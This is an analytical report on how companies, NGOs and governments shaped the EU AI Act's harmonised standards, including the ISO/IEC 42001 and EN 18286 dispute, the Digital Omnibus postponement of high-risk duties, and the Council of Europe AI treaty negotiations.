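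The evidence on the national committees is firmer, because a few national bodies publish their members' names. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, academics and researchers 18 per cent, and civil society 4 per cent. The British committee had 89 members, more than half of them from industry and two from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and there were more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations. These committees decide how their countries vote, so their membership matters more than that of JTC 21's working groups.

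The figures favour an industry majority, at least if industry includes consultancies, but not a majority of large technology companies. More than half of the 54 corporate representatives in the Observatory's sample worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13, worked for American ones, the same number as came from civil society. The Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, while most European companies had one. The investigation mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Gornet's figure of three in four is not industry's share of the seats, because her private category also includes consumer groups, trade unions, think tanks and the standards bodies themselves.

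### Who does the work

Most committee members hardly take part, so a seat means little by itself. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that around fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups. An officer of a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few people writing, a handful of well-prepared participants from any side can have a large effect, and they can't be identified from a count of members.

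An academic told Gornet in an interview that within ten seconds of making a proposal, seven people from seven countries had objected, all of them working for the same company under the same team leader. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from different countries who voiced very similar opinions and had the same line manager. The two accounts are so alike that they may come from one person, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. But two more of Gornet's interviewees had seen similar behaviour, and Dornier, speaking under her own name, recalled an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country.

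Interviewees from universities, small firms and consumer groups also described how large companies weaken a text. They said company experts argue that the field is too immature for metrics, ask for guidance instead of requirements, and submit comments that remove important words. Some, they said, spend hours on one paragraph until others give up. Turning a requirement into guidance would dilute the text, but the interviewees did not provide before-and-after versions, and they were describing opponents. Gornet notes that her interviewees probably saw the conversations as a chance to defend their positions.

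Experts from large companies said that the committee needs their knowledge of how companies build AI systems, and some people outside those companies agreed. Experts within industry, and those outside it, also disagree among themselves about how strict a standard should be. Small firms often want precise instructions because they cannot afford to work out their own method of compliance. Academic computer scientists wanted as much technical detail as possible, to close loopholes. Some civil society experts, however, preferred standards that make companies document and disclose their decisions, because they did not think a standards committee should decide how much harm to fundamental rights is acceptable. Industry experts also asked for standards that leave the thresholds to the company, so a standard without thresholds is weak evidence that companies got their way.

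Companies also gain visibility by providing venues and sponsorship for plenaries. The February 2024 plenary was held at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Asked about Dublin, the European Commission said that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next plenary was held at a university in Bath. Such support probably earns companies goodwill, but nobody has linked either meeting to a change in a standard.

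### What NGOs and small firms have gained

Organisations other than companies hold some of the important posts. According to the European Commission, SBS, which represents small firms, provides the convenor of Working Group 2, where experts draft the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These standards are among the most important for safety. An ETUC representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness with a co-chair from ANEC, which also has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work.

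A convenor runs the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus. In CEN-CENELEC's *Meet young professionals in European Standardization* (2025), the Swiss standards expert Tiphanie Bent called the role of chairs and convenors "key" and said that some countries barely send anyone to the working group. Where few people attend, the convenor's judgement presumably carries more weight. But a convenor is supposed to help the whole group agree, and cannot simply write in what small firms want.

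NGOs without such a post rely on submitting many contributions and finding allies among academics and small firms. One civil society expert described the strategy to Gornet as "contribute, contribute, contribute", and said that influence grows with the amount a group submits. NGOs concentrate on a few standards, such as those on risk management and trustworthiness. In October 2025, ANEC held a training session for civil society groups as part of a project to produce a fundamental rights checklist for comments on the draft standards.

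It is hard to say what NGO participation has achieved. NGO participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but neither the Observatory, Gornet nor the Commission identifies a clause that an NGO changed. The clearest documented success is a procedural one, the inclusiveness task group that JTC 21 created in January 2023 on the joint initiative of SBS and ETUC. The lack of a textual example does not prove that NGOs failed, because the drafts are confidential and an NGO that did win a change could hardly prove it in public. Most claims about company influence on the committee have the same problem.

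One dispute suggests that companies can lose. JTC 21 planned a "trustworthiness framework", a standard combining many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, accuracy and robustness. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that industry opposed the idea at first and that support from the Commission, which has no vote on the committee, helped it survive. Another said that the group needed two years to agree on two paragraphs proposing the project. This is testimony rather than a documentary record, but it is consistent with ETUC's report in December 2025 that the committee was preparing internal ballots on both parts of the framework.

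## How international standards became the starting draft for European ones

JTC 21's experts could base some of their standards on existing international ones. SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, started writing standards in 2018, three years before JTC 21 was formed. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of SC 42's texts cover topics in the Commission's request and that JTC 21 can adopt them directly. An adopted text keeps its definitions and structure, so a choice made at SC 42 can settle a European question before JTC 21 discusses it.

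Two cooperation agreements favour using international standards as the starting point for European ones. The Vienna Agreement of 1991, between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, between CENELEC and IEC, let the organisations share the work on a standard instead of doing it twice. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the agreements give "appropriate priority" to international cooperation, provided that the international standards meet European legislative and market requirements. A European committee may therefore depart from an international standard where EU law demands it, but someone has to argue for the change when a finished text already exists.

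According to a CEN-CENELEC report from December 2023, 35 per cent of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81 per cent of CENELEC's from IEC. JTC 21's official scope, reproduced on the standards retailer iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* page, requires the committee to consider international standards and names SC 42. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair, Hallensleben, published a dashboard showing that more than a third of JTC 21's standards under development had a high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC texts.

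Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make a reasonable case, in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, that European standards should reuse clauses from international standards wherever possible, because this spares companies conflicting rules and brings supporting tools to market sooner. They make an exception for duties that exist only in European law, which they want European standards to define precisely. Kris Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that international compatibility mostly helps companies that operate in several jurisdictions, and helps small firms less.

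### Who holds the pen at SC 42

In January 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened working groups, as did a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Chairs and convenors serve fixed terms, so some may have since left these roles.

Editors have particular influence over a first draft because they propose its wording. National bodies can still change the text, but anyone who wants different wording has to argue against the editor's. JTC 21's dashboard named an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

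Data on the wider membership are poor. A 2004 study of ISO found that industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and NGOs 3 per cent. Several people who knew both AI committees shared with the Observatory their impression that large technology companies are almost the only participants in SC 42, while JTC 21 is more diverse.

NGOs can take part in SC 42 in much the same ways as in JTC 21, through a national standards body or as a liaison organisation. The foreword to ISO/IEC 42001, reprinted in iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, lists non-governmental organisations in liaison among the participants. But the four Annex III organisations do not get liaison status automatically, and Dornier, formerly of BEUC, said that using it would mean doubling their resources.

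Civil society groups that are absent from SC 42 also lose influence in Europe. Several interviewees told the Observatory that company experts at JTC 21 would say they were about to discuss a file at SC 42, which left out anyone who could not attend SC 42. The newsletter that ETUC hosts for civil society groups covers both committees, so these groups can at least follow the international work.

### The push to adopt ISO/IEC 42001

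Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In its May 2023 request, the Commission asked for a European standard on quality management. SC 42 was then finishing ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI activities, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. A Microsoft employee who had edited that text at SC 42 also became the editor of the corresponding item at JTC 21.

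An anonymous expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make ISO/IEC 42001 the standard for Article 17. Companies that already followed the international standard would then have gained the presumption of conformity in Europe with little extra work.

Other members, including Hallensleben on the record, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products, so the two do not fit together well. A company can have exemplary committees, policies and records and still sell a recruitment tool that discriminates. The objection applies less to Article 17, which does regulate a company's processes. But the Act requires those processes to ensure that each system complies with it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose most of its own objectives.

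The argument delayed work on quality management for more than a year. It ended in a compromise that JTC 21 would start its own project and review the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest.

The Commission grew more critical of the international standards over the same period. In 2023 its Joint Research Centre concluded that important elements of the international work did not fully match the Act's requirements. According to the standards expert Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the Act's final text. The standard then dropped out of the plans for harmonisation. By January 2025 the Commission had told the Observatory in writing that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not align with the AI Act". It gave the example of risk, which ISO understands as risk to the organisation.

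JTC 21's own text, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry in October 2025 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* page on the standard. By the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced the standard's publication as the first in support of the AI Act. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date of legal effect.

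ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard, and did so first. JTC 21 sent it to enquiry in November 2025, and the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists the European version as valid from 1 April 2026, with "None" in the field for directives or regulations. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) states that the European version has no technical differences from the international text. A firm can therefore be certified to the European standard without gaining a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. This was a defeat for companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to count for Article 17.

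### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative. An organisation using the standard sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, identifies the risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and has designated managers approve whatever risk remains. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with people's fundamental rights.

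The two can lead to different decisions. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. In the firm's tests, the software wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants, but 8 per cent of those with career gaps due to illness or caring for relatives. Customers will use it on 10,000 qualified applicants with such gaps each year, so the three-percentage-point difference means 300 additional wrongful rejections a year. Retraining the model would remove the difference but cost €400,000. The firm's lawyers estimate a one-in-ten chance of a €1 million claim if nothing changes.

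A firm that weighs risk to its own objectives multiplies the two figures and gets an expected loss of €100,000, a quarter of the cost of retraining. An early launch would also bring in revenue, which counts as a positive effect of uncertainty. The managers accept the risk, record their reasons and sell the product.

A firm that weighs risk to health, safety and rights starts with the harm to the 300 people. That harm is nearly certain, so the firm has to assess how severe it is. For risks to rights, prEN 18286 lists factors to consider, including the number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it falls on children or others at disproportionate risk, but the list does not include the firm's revenue. Article 9 of the Act then requires the provider to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Retraining is feasible, so the firm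 has to retrain the model or find an equally effective remedy.

The contrast is less stark in the full text of ISO/IEC 42001. It requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, and to define a process for assessing a system's impact on them. A note also lets the organisation adopt its own sector's definition of risk, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, which defines risk in terms of harm. A conscientious firm could follow the standard and still retrain its model. But an auditor would have little ground for objecting to a firm that had assessed the 300 rejections, applied its own criteria and accepted them.

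The draft European standard, prEN 18286, changes what a provider has to count when assessing risk, but it still lets the provider decide how much harm is acceptable. The provider reviews each system to check that its risks remain acceptable "as determined by the provider's AI risk management system".

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its structure and core definitions from a template that ISO uses for all its management standards, including those on information security. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition until the European committee had to apply it to a law. Inheritance therefore explains the definition's presence better than lobbying by AI companies does, although the companies would have gained from it in Europe, where it would have let them set rights against "opportunity and profit".

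### What the European text kept

The results of the line-by-line exercise are visible in prEN 18286. Notes mark its clauses on management responsibility, quality policy and quality objectives as modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, and its clause on documenting failures to meet a requirement as identical to one in that standard. An annex matches most of the main chapters of the two texts.

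| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Must suit the organisation's purpose and commit it to meeting applicable requirements | Must commit the provider to meeting applicable requirements and carry out its strategy for complying with the law |
| Dealing with risk | The organisation sets risk criteria and its managers accept the remaining risk | The provider runs a risk management system aimed at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights |

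The small edit in the first row changes whose goals the system serves. Similarly, the draft prEN 18286 limits "quality" to compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes what customers expect.

The annex shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the chapter on operation and control, which contains many of the draft's most concrete safety provisions. A provider must monitor its systems for as long as they are in use and report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone has died and 15 days in other cases. These deadlines come from the Act, so the committee had little room to negotiate them.

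Shared clauses are weak evidence of company influence. Another annex matches prEN 18286 to ISO 9001 in much the same way, because ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 follow a common template. A European standard on quality management would probably still have chapters called planning, support and performance evaluation if Microsoft's editor had never worked on ISO/IEC 42001.

The presumption of conformity that EN 18286 offers also has a gap in risk management, the area that matters most for safety. The draft's table of legal correspondence covers the duty to have a risk management system only if the provider's system complies with Article 9. For the content of that system, prEN 18286 refers to a separate standard, prEN 18228, which was still a working draft in October 2025. How strict the European rules on risk are will depend more on prEN 18228 than on prEN 18286.

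The scope of the enquiry draft covered organizations that provide AI systems, and the final version adds that the standard is primarily for those that supply high-risk ones. This addition removes no legal duty, though it may at first look like dilution, because Article 17 only ever applied to providers of high-risk systems.

### Requirements and recommendations

Bisconti and Galisai set out four verbs that have fixed meanings in standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An auditor can fail a company for ignoring a "shall" but not a "should". In a harmonised standard the difference also has legal weight, because only requirements contribute to the presumption of conformity.

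The expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies had often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". Hallensleben, speaking under his own name, said that many stakeholders prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements. His remark is good evidence of what companies wanted, but it does not show that they caused the standards to be limited to recommendations.

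The claim does not fit ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that companies most wanted Europe to adopt. Its main clauses use "shall" throughout, requiring an organisation to set risk criteria, define a process for assessing risk, keep records and obtain its managers' approval. For European purposes, the standard lacked requirements about the product and the people affected by it. The claim fits other SC 42 texts better, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, which offers only guidance.

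The rules of standards bodies may also help explain why international texts are soft. Lewis and colleagues note that the guidelines of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid creating barriers to trade, and that SC 42 has confined ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports, which contain no requirements. A standard meant for organisations in any country can hardly prescribe how to protect rights that national laws define differently. These limits account well for the missing rights provisions but less well for the missing technical ones, since a method for testing robustness does not depend on the country.

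For those, the state of the science offers a better reason. The same model can give different answers to the same question, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. A general standard also cannot set one acceptable miss rate for all uses, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Company experts at JTC 21 have used the same argument to ask for guidance instead of requirements. The argument serves their interests but may also be correct, and readers cannot tell from the choice of verb alone which consideration prevailed.

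Nobody has published an example of a company persuading SC 42 to change a "shall" to a "should", so the claim rests on one anonymous insider's account of a pattern. That account is plausible for some texts but wrong for the best-known one.

The European text offers a partial check, because JTC 21 wrote it to support a law and civil society took part. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The enquiry draft still uses the weaker verbs for several protections. A provider "should consider" consulting people whose rights a system may affect, even though an example beside one of these clauses describes consulting workers about recruitment software as essential. A provider "can" also set up a confidential channel for reporting concerns, a provision adapted from guidance in ISO/IEC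 42001.

BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) confirms that the final standard still covers consultation. Companies may have resisted a firmer duty to consult, since their experts also sat on JTC 21. But Article 17 does not list consulting affected people among the parts of a quality management system, so those who wanted a mandatory requirement had no clause of the law to cite.

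## How late standards postponed legal duties

EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about ten weeks after the duties it supports were originally due to start. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, providers of high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment had to comply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed that date by 16 months, citing a shortage of standards as one reason. JTC 21's lateness therefore contributed to the postponement, although it has no power to amend the Act.

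### Why companies wait for a standard

A provider can comply with the Act without any standard, since standards are only an easier way to prove compliance under Article 40. But it then has to decide for itself how accurate or robust a system must be, and an authority may later disagree. If a standard appears after it has set up its own procedures, the provider may have to redo part of the work.

For some products, manufacturers must also bring in an outside assessor when a standard is missing. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they apply harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is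 not one of those requirements, so applying it does not meet this condition.

Late standards therefore cost companies money. They also give companies an argument for postponing a duty without having to object to the duty itself.

### The missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with high-risk duties due on 2 August 2026, or a year later for systems inside products |
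| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect, six days before the first duties were due |
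| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk systems inside products |

Official sources disagree about the extended deadline. *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), gives August 2025. The JTC 21 secretariat gives August 2026 in *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), its slides for a working party of national governments, which the Council of the European Union circulated. The secretariat is more likely to be right, because it presented the slides in September 2025 and treated the deadline as still to come. If so, EN 18286 met the extended deadline and the other standards missed it.

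According to EPRS, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act on 21 October 2026, and the rest were under development, including those on risk management, datasets, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

In the September slides, the secretariat also forecast that it would deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, when the high-risk duties would already be starting or in force. Two months before the Commission proposed a postponement, governments therefore knew that most companies would have to comply without standards unless the duties were delayed.

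### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, would have tied the start of the duties for high-risk systems to the availability of standards. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available, and systems inside products after 12 months. Without that confirmation, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products.

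Commission officials met representatives of the member states on 15 December 2025, and their slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), addressed why the proposal used a trigger instead of simply moving the dates. Parliament and Council chose to move the dates. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has no trigger and adopts the two latest dates in the Commission's proposal as fixed dates.

The choice between a trigger and fixed dates affects the incentives of everyone on JTC 21. With the trigger, slower drafting could have meant later duties. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, recruitment tools would have had to comply in July. If it had confirmed in April, they would have had until October. A company that wanted more time would therefore have had a reason to delay the committee's work. With fixed dates, a late standard leaves companies with the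 same duties and less help in meeting them. But fixed dates discourage delay only if companies believe the dates will hold, and lawmakers have already moved them once because standards were missing.

The adopted text gives late standards as one reason for the new dates, but the dates do not depend on when the standards are finished. The European Parliament and Council also cite delays by the Commission in issuing common specifications and guidance, and by member states in setting up national supervisory authorities. Even if JTC 21 had delivered everything on time, some countries would still have lacked an authority to enforce the rules.

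For some systems, the postponement could become a permanent exemption. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital to the amending law, one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, although under the original date it would have had to meet them from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Act always had an exemption for older systems, but 16 more months of sales will extend it to more systems, which dilutes the safety provisions. The amount of dilution depends on how strictly authorities interpret "significant changes", since most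 software companies update their products often.

Frontier developers gained little from the new dates, at least as developers of models, because the omnibus left the start date for duties on general-purpose models at August 2025.

Late standards do not explain several of the other amendments. Companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, only to take measures that support it. A new definition of "safety component" keeps some AI in regulated products out of the high-risk category, such as AI that only improves performance or convenience. The Commission also lost its power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union. But lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also told the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies comply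 with the AI Act and product laws together, which gives the standards bodies more work.

### Who asked for more time

Industry associations campaigned for changes to the Act well before the Commission proposed any. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE says it has led industry's calls for simplification since early 2025, and it published detailed recommendations that June. In February 2026 it cited missing standards and guidance as grounds for a pause. It also treated the pause as a step towards changing the duties, arguing that without the time pressure lawmakers could assess whether the Act works in practice "and where it needs to be improved".

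The European Commission counted 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. It also held many bilateral meetings and asked member states for their views. The Commission reports broad agreement among respondents that certain digital laws should be simpler to apply. That is much vaguer than agreement on postponing the high-risk duties, and the consultations also covered data and cybersecurity law. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. However, there appears to have been at least one other option, since Parliament and Council later replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates.

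In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the consumer group BEUC asked lawmakers to reconsider the "Stop-the-Clock" approach, but they kept it. The Commission had also wanted to drop the duty to register systems that fall within a high-risk area but that their providers consider exempt. The adopted law keeps that duty but requires less information. This outcome matches BEUC's position, but, as with companies, a match alone does not prove influence.

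Some critics of the Act were also dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because they only postponed those demands.

Industry asked for a pause and got one, but its influence is hard to separate from the effect of the standards being late. The secretariat's forecast would have worried governments even without any lobbying. Lobbying probably had more influence on the amendments unrelated to standards.

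### Why the standards were late

In slides for the Council of the European Union, the JTC 21 secretariat said the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, because consensus among many interests takes time, and because many of the experts joining the work had never drafted a standard. The secretariat was explaining its own delay, so its account needs checking against other evidence.

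The evidence for technical difficulty is good. In November 2025, two and a half years after the first request, ETUC's newsletter reported that the committee had only just approved new scopes for both parts of the trustworthiness framework. Working drafts on datasets and on bias were expected in December, though the dates were tentative. In February 2025, Commission officials had found problems with the drafts' structure and level of detail. The slow consensus is also well documented. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, for example, held up work on quality management for more than a year. The point about inexperienced experts is plausible, but the secretariat gave no figures.

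The European Commission requested the standards while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act, so the experts began work on a law that was still changing. They had 23 months to finish. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission's October 2026 proposal to overhaul European standard-setting aimed to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation, which was late for the AI Act but faster than average. This suggests that the original deadline was never realistic.

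There is much less evidence that large companies slowed the work on purpose. Some of Gornet's interviewees said that company experts spent hours on single paragraphs. This would certainly have slowed the committee, but the experts may have been trying to get the wording they wanted. The ISO/IEC 42001 dispute is even weaker evidence of deliberate delay, because the companies involved wanted JTC 21 to adopt a text that already existed. If they had succeeded, Europe would have had a quality management standard sooner, though one that fitted the Act badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on AI agents, which is a different concern from deliberate delay.

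Companies also had mixed incentives to stall the standards. Until November 2025 the law had fixed dates, so a company that stalled risked facing the duties without a presumption of conformity. Stalling made sense only for a company that expected lawmakers to postpone the duties. Some may have expected this, since industry began asking for changes early.

In November 2025, JTC 21's risk management group was still reviewing requests to reconsider parts of its draft. A list of who filed those requests and how many changed the text would help distinguish obstruction from ordinary disagreement. If the committee has such a list, its confidentiality rules keep outsiders from seeing it.

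### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board oversees their standards programme. On 30 September 2025, it stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. In mid-October it adopted what it called exceptional measures. If a draft received a positive vote at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.

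According to ETUC, some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them.

Dropping the formal vote deprives NGOs of leverage, even though they can't vote themselves. Drafters revise a text after the enquiry to deal with comments, and national bodies can reject the revised version in the formal vote. An NGO whose comments the drafters have ignored can therefore try to persuade a few national delegations to vote no.

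The small drafting groups probably matter more. Companies that pay staff to follow the committee full-time can easily supply active experts, whereas the consumer experts ANEC trained in 2025 were just starting. A working group that sees a nearly finished text can correct it but will struggle to change its structure. Still, ANEC had experts in every working group, and a representative of small firms led the one on risk management, so neither consumers nor small firms were necessarily shut out. There is no public list of the groups' members, so outsiders can't tell who gained.

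Small firms have reason to want standards written both quickly and carefully, because they need time to apply them and depend on their precision. Providers of stand-alone systems have more than 13 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of their duties, but the interval is shrinking for the other standards. The Commission's original proposal allowed six months between its confirmation and the start of the duties. To give providers that long, the Commission would have to cite the remaining standards by the beginning of June 2027.

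## Companies, NGOs and states in the Council of Europe treaty talks

Companies had much less access to the Council of Europe's treaty talks than they have to the AI standards committees, where their employees help write the text and sit on the national bodies that vote on it. From early 2023, governments drafted the treaty among themselves, and companies and NGOs saw the results later. Even so, the finished treaty is stricter about governments' own use of AI than about private companies' use. This suits the companies, but it is hard to establish whether they influenced it.

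### Who could attend, speak and vote

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the treaty, met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, each of the 46 member states had one vote. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel could send representatives but not vote. The same applied to UN agencies and the Council of Europe's own bodies, such as its Parliamentary Assembly.

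Internet companies with a standing partnership with the Council of Europe could attend as observers. *CAHAI Composition* (2022), published by the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, lists the members of the committee that did the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. It names Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, along with telecoms operators and trade associations such as DIGITALEUROPE, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

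Another 21 organisations kept the observer seats they had held in the preparatory committee. Most were NGOs, professional bodies or research institutes, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Human Rights Watch, but the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a global business federation, also had a seat. Newcomers needed every member state's agreement, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews with people who took part in the talks or know the field. This rule probably kept out companies as well as NGOs. In all, Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry.

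Companies do not seem to have outnumbered NGOs at the meetings. ICC (2023) described "strong representation from civil society" at the January 2023 plenary and added that Meta and Microsoft had attended. Hoxtell also mentioned IBM and Telefónica, and found that company attendance fell considerably after a full working draft came out in July 2023. Microsoft, at least, has kept up its ties with the organisation and signed a cooperation agreement with it on human rights and AI in October 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

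### How governments closed the drafting

The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, prepared the first draft of the treaty with the Council of Europe's secretariat. They could build on a December 2021 paper by the preparatory committee, which had let companies and NGOs into its working groups.

In January 2023, as negotiations began, the drafting moved to a group that only potential parties to the treaty could attend. The United States had reportedly asked for this. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United Kingdom and some EU countries also supported it, while the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, at first wanted NGOs to attend but then gave way. Officials said that a closed group would work faster and that governments, whose positions had been leaking, would speak more candidly in it.

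The new rule admitted governments that had no vote, such as the United States and Japan, and shut out parts of the Council of Europe itself. Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, reported in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that she could attend only the plenary meetings. The drafting group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, so late that the plenary had "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

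NGOs objected from the start. In January 2023 the Conference of INGOs, which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, joined other civil society observers in urging the committee to keep the treaty's scope broad and let NGOs participate meaningfully. Six months later a group of observers wrote to the chair that they "deeply regret" their exclusion, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). They had a good procedural argument, since the committee's terms of reference mention strengthening civil society's "meaningful participation" in its work, but the drafting group stayed closed to them.

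Observers could still comment on drafts in writing, propose wording and speak in plenary, and the committee published drafts in February, July and December 2023. But they had little time to respond, and they could not consult their own members about the drafting group's papers, which were confidential. These restrictions applied to companies as well as NGOs. An NGO representative told Hoxtell that NGOs often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure the committee had noted them.

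### The clause on private companies

The most disputed clause was Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope. The Parliamentary Assembly had called in 2020 for a treaty that covered private companies as well as public authorities, and the preparatory committee took the same position. The committee's public consultation in 2021 drew 260 responses, and respondents disagreed about regulating the private sector directly. Some, particularly from business and technical communities, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation. Others argued that voluntary self-regulation could supplement or even replace binding rules.

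The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector, including contractors working for public bodies. It wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover other private companies only if a state chose to include them. The EU favoured an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. A determined government could reach the same result either way, but under an opt-out it would have to exempt its companies publicly, and if it did nothing, the treaty would cover them.

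The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December contained three options, because the governments had not agreed.

| Version | How it treats companies not acting for a public body |
|---|---|
| Preparatory committee, 2021 | Covered |
| US proposal, June 2023, as reported | Covered only where a state declares that they are |
| December 2023, Option A | Covered |
| December 2023, Option B | Not covered directly, but states take "appropriate steps" to realise the treaty in respect of them |
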